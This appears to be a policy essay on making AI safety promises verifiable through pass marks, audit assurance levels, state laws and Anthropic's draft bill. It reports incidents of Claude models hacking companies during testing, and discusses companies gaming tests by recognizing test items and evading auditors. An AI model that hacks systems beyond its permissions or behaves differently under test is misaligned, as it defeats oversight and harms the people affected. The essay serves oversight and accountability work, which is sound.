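A company should not be able to excuse a failure later by citing a condition it did not list. Google added an exception for hospitals ten months after it promised to delete records of visits to medical facilities. Under this rule, the exception would have applied only from the day Google filed it.

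The form also has to keep conditions separate from performance. The three-hour wait is a fair condition because a parent can check when they linked the accounts. But only OpenAI can see whether its software detected a conversation and whether a reviewer thought it serious. If OpenAI could list those as conditions, it could excuse every missing alert, much as Google excused the clinic visits that its systems had not identified. Both steps should instead count toward the pass mark, so that a missed conversation is a failure whatever the cause.

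### How many alerts out of 300

Suppose the system really does send a timely alert for 95% of serious conversations. Chance will still move the result of any one test. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent conversations, about 95% of tests will give a result within

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 300, the range is roughly 92.5% to 97.5%, or 278 to 292 alerts.

The obvious pass mark, 285 alerts out of 300, would be unfair. A company whose system met the 95% target exactly would fail 43% of the time through bad luck. Three verdicts would work better than two:

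- With 277 alerts or fewer, the test is good evidence that the true rate is below 95%. A system at exactly 95% would do this badly only about 3% of the time.
- With 292 or more, the test is good evidence that the true rate is above 95%, since a system at exactly 95% would do this well only about 3% of the time.
- Anything in between is consistent with the promise but doesn't prove it.

If a regulator plans to act on the result, the pass mark should therefore be 278. That mark is lenient, since a system with a true rate of 90% would pass about 7% of the time, and one at 92% more than a third of the time. If testers used 1,200 conversations, the range for a true rate of 95% would shrink to about 93.8% to 96.2%.

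The average can also hide a serious failure. If 30 of the 300 conversations are about self-starvation and the system misses half of them but catches everything else, it still scores 95%. The results report should therefore give a figure for each topic. Testers also should not write 300 versions of the same few sentences, because the formula assumes the conversations are independent.

A system that sent an alert after every conversation would pass this test, so the filing also needs a pass mark for false alarms, which are harder to test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a real crisis, and the system catches 95% of those but also sends an alert for 1% of the harmless ones. Parents would then get about ten false alerts for every correct one. Yet a tester who tried 300 harmless conversations would expect only three false alerts. OpenAI could measure the problem much better by having outside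 experts read a random sample of the conversations that triggered alerts to parents.

### What an auditor would see

The results report would still be the company's own account. To check it, someone outside the company would need access to its records, and readers would need to know how much access that person had. They would learn this from the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026.

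| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents, usually over some weeks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| 2: moderate | Parts of the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, records of computing power and past incidents, and interviews with staff, over months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
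| 3: high | All models and training data, any decision or process, and continuous monitoring over several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records from all the company's hardware, plus unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

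The estimates for the top two levels assumed that companies and funders would soon invest heavily. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level 1. Under their timetable, level 2 should be feasible by now.

They guessed, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the state laws on AI safety, would spend about 0.2% of that revenue on a $1 million audit.

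The right level depends on the promise. A level 1 auditor could run the 300 test conversations, and a level 2 auditor could also repeat a sample of OpenAI's own tests and look for cherry-picked results. For a pledge of computing power, a level 2 auditor could read the allocation records but would have to trust that they were complete. Only a level 3 auditor would track computing closely enough to confirm that no large training run was missing from them.

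An audit can also reach a wrong conclusion about a company even if its findings about what it examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens, such as a company submitting its safest product while running a riskier one elsewhere, or relaxing a filter the week after the auditor leaves. They suggest that an audit's conclusion should expire when the facts behind it change. For example, if OpenAI raised the level of distress needed to trigger an alert, the old test result should no longer count.

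### Models that never leave the company

If a requirement applied only to released products, a company could avoid it by keeping a model for its own use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover such models because they can cause harm without being released, and because internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product.

The incidents of 2026 support their argument. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies during testing were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

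A company may need to switch safeguards off to test the worst a model can do. The filing should allow this, but it should specify which safeguards apply inside the company and when staff may remove them, so that an auditor can compare those rules with the logs.

### What the newest rules require

California's SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws. The others are New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which passed in July 2026. In the EU, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Each of these includes only parts of the form.

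| Item | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark | The company | The company | The company |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | Published with a justification within 30 days | Recorded in a changelog |
| Results for a new model | Public summary by the day of release | Public summary by the day of release | Report to the EU's AI Office |
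| Outside check | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit from 2028 | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 72 hours | Reported within 72 hours | Deadline depends on the harm |

The RAISE Act also requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both for false statements and for breaking the company's own framework. The new state office that administers the law can impose further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency, so it might be able to require a pass mark and a list of conditions without a new statute, at least for promises about catastrophic risk.

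Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's compliance with the law every year and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. The law also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), which should make reports easier to compare.

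The Illinois audits could still repeat the main weakness of PwC's work for Facebook. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The 2012 Facebook order used similar wording, and PwC judged the company against criteria that management had chosen. AI auditing has far fewer settled standards than accounting. If a company's framework contains only vague promises, an auditor can find full compliance without learning much about safety. A pass mark in the framework would give the auditor something definite to test.

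The state laws would also not cover the parent alerts. Brundage and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence and help with self-harm. The EU Code covers them partially. A requirement meant to cover announced protections in general would have to apply to any published safety claim, not only those about catastrophes.

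### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) reports the details in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access".

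The timing of the risk assessments is the most useful requirement for checking promises. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Under Amodei's plan, an assessment of that model would have existed from the start of training, although the public might not have seen the sensitive parts.

Amodei also announced two measures that show why the form is needed, because outsiders can't check either of them. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research meant to improve future models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. For the waiting period, Anthropic would need to define which research counts and when training ends, since developers often continue to adjust a model after the main run. Its embedded evaluators could then compare the dates in the logs.

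Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft required evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The company under evaluation could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, Commerce would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe.

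Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the draft because evaluators could certify themselves and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the compulsory audits in Illinois might never have begun. Hashim prefers the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would also override those laws but sets requirements for evaluators.

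The criticism of the evaluator rules is persuasive, partly because Anthropic had earlier proposed stricter ones. Its June 2026 framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that no company could pick the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wants in law, and that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Amodei's November principles partly address the critics' objections, since they include licensed testers and a power to block models through an administrative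 process. They are still an outline, and the wording of a new bill would show whether Anthropic has changed its position.

### Would companies promise less?

If a company can be fined for breaking an exact promise but not a vague one, it has a reason to be vague. Anthropic may have responded to this incentive when it dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 made safety frameworks binding, though it gave other reasons. But Google DeepMind removed the "2x" from its research threshold before the law took effect, so companies can retreat from exact promises even when no fine is possible.

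The reporting rule could reduce this effect by penalizing false reports but not missed targets. If a company promised 95% and measured 88%, it would be fined for reporting 95%. If it published the 88%, it would have to correct its advertising but would pay no fine under the rule. Companies would then risk little by setting ambitious targets and reporting honestly, and a competitor that wrote "none" under "pass mark" would look worse by comparison.

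Some companies would still promise less, and the public would lose some useful commitments. But a vague promise is worth less because nobody can tell whether the company kept it. Where a protection is essential, lawmakers should set the minimum themselves, as the states did when they negotiated Meta's daily time limit for teenagers.

### Gaming the tests and helping attackers

A company that knew the 300 conversations could train its detector to recognize them. The expert panel should therefore publish the rules for what counts as a serious conversation but keep the conversations secret and replace them after each round. The company could dispute a verdict once the testers had retired that set.

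Secrecy won't help if the company can recognize the test accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. This approach suits an AI model better than a parental alert, which depends on the company's real software and staff. To test the alerts, testers would need accounts with ordinary histories, and they would need to spread the tests over several weeks to avoid overloading the reviewers who handle real emergencies. The auditor could compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, since a large gap would suggest that the company had treated the tests differently. Public bodies can also run unannounced tests. The US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, carried out covert tests of chatbots in 2026.

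Disclosure can also help people evade a safeguard. If Meta published how many searches for self-harm trigger an alert, a teenager could stop one search short. Parents need to know who is eligible, how long the alert takes and how often it fails, and a teenager wouldn't learn from any of this how to avoid an alert. Parents don't need the trigger number, which the company could give to the auditor and the regulator in a confidential annex.

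Failure rates are more sensitive in security, because a report that a company's defenses stopped only 60% of attempted thefts might attract more thieves. The company could get time to fix the weakness before publication, as software makers usually do when a researcher reports a flaw, but the report should still appear by a fixed date. If a company refuses to show the auditor something without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

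### Who should pay the auditor

Illinois forbids the auditor and the company to hold a financial interest in each other, but the company still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues argue that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may expect to lose next year's work if its report is harsh. Other industries limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Because there are so few leading AI companies to audit, specialist firms might be unable to stay under such a limit.

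A regulator could instead assign the auditor and pay it from a fund that all the companies contribute to. New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of running the program, but the state would need a new power to spend that money on audits. A regulator with little expertise might also choose auditors badly or favor firms it knows. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a separate body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, much as the US has for accounting firms. They wanted progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

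### The free speech objection

In the US, a company could also argue that a compulsory report violates its right to free speech, as the social media company X did successfully in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law had required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies express views on politically contentious subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

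The form would require facts about a company's own service, such as the number of alerts that arrived within 60 minutes. Courts generally give the government more room to require factual, uncontroversial information of this kind than to require opinions. The company would have to report the number only after choosing to advertise the alert feature, and the government can already punish false advertising without violating free speech.

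Some entries would be easier to challenge than others. If the state defined "harmful content" and made every platform report how much it removed, the case would be much more like X's. A safer rule would require each company to report results against its own definition. The pass mark for the parent alerts falls between the two, because outside experts decide which conversations are serious. OpenAI would have less reason to object if it chose the clinical standard itself and the experts only applied it.
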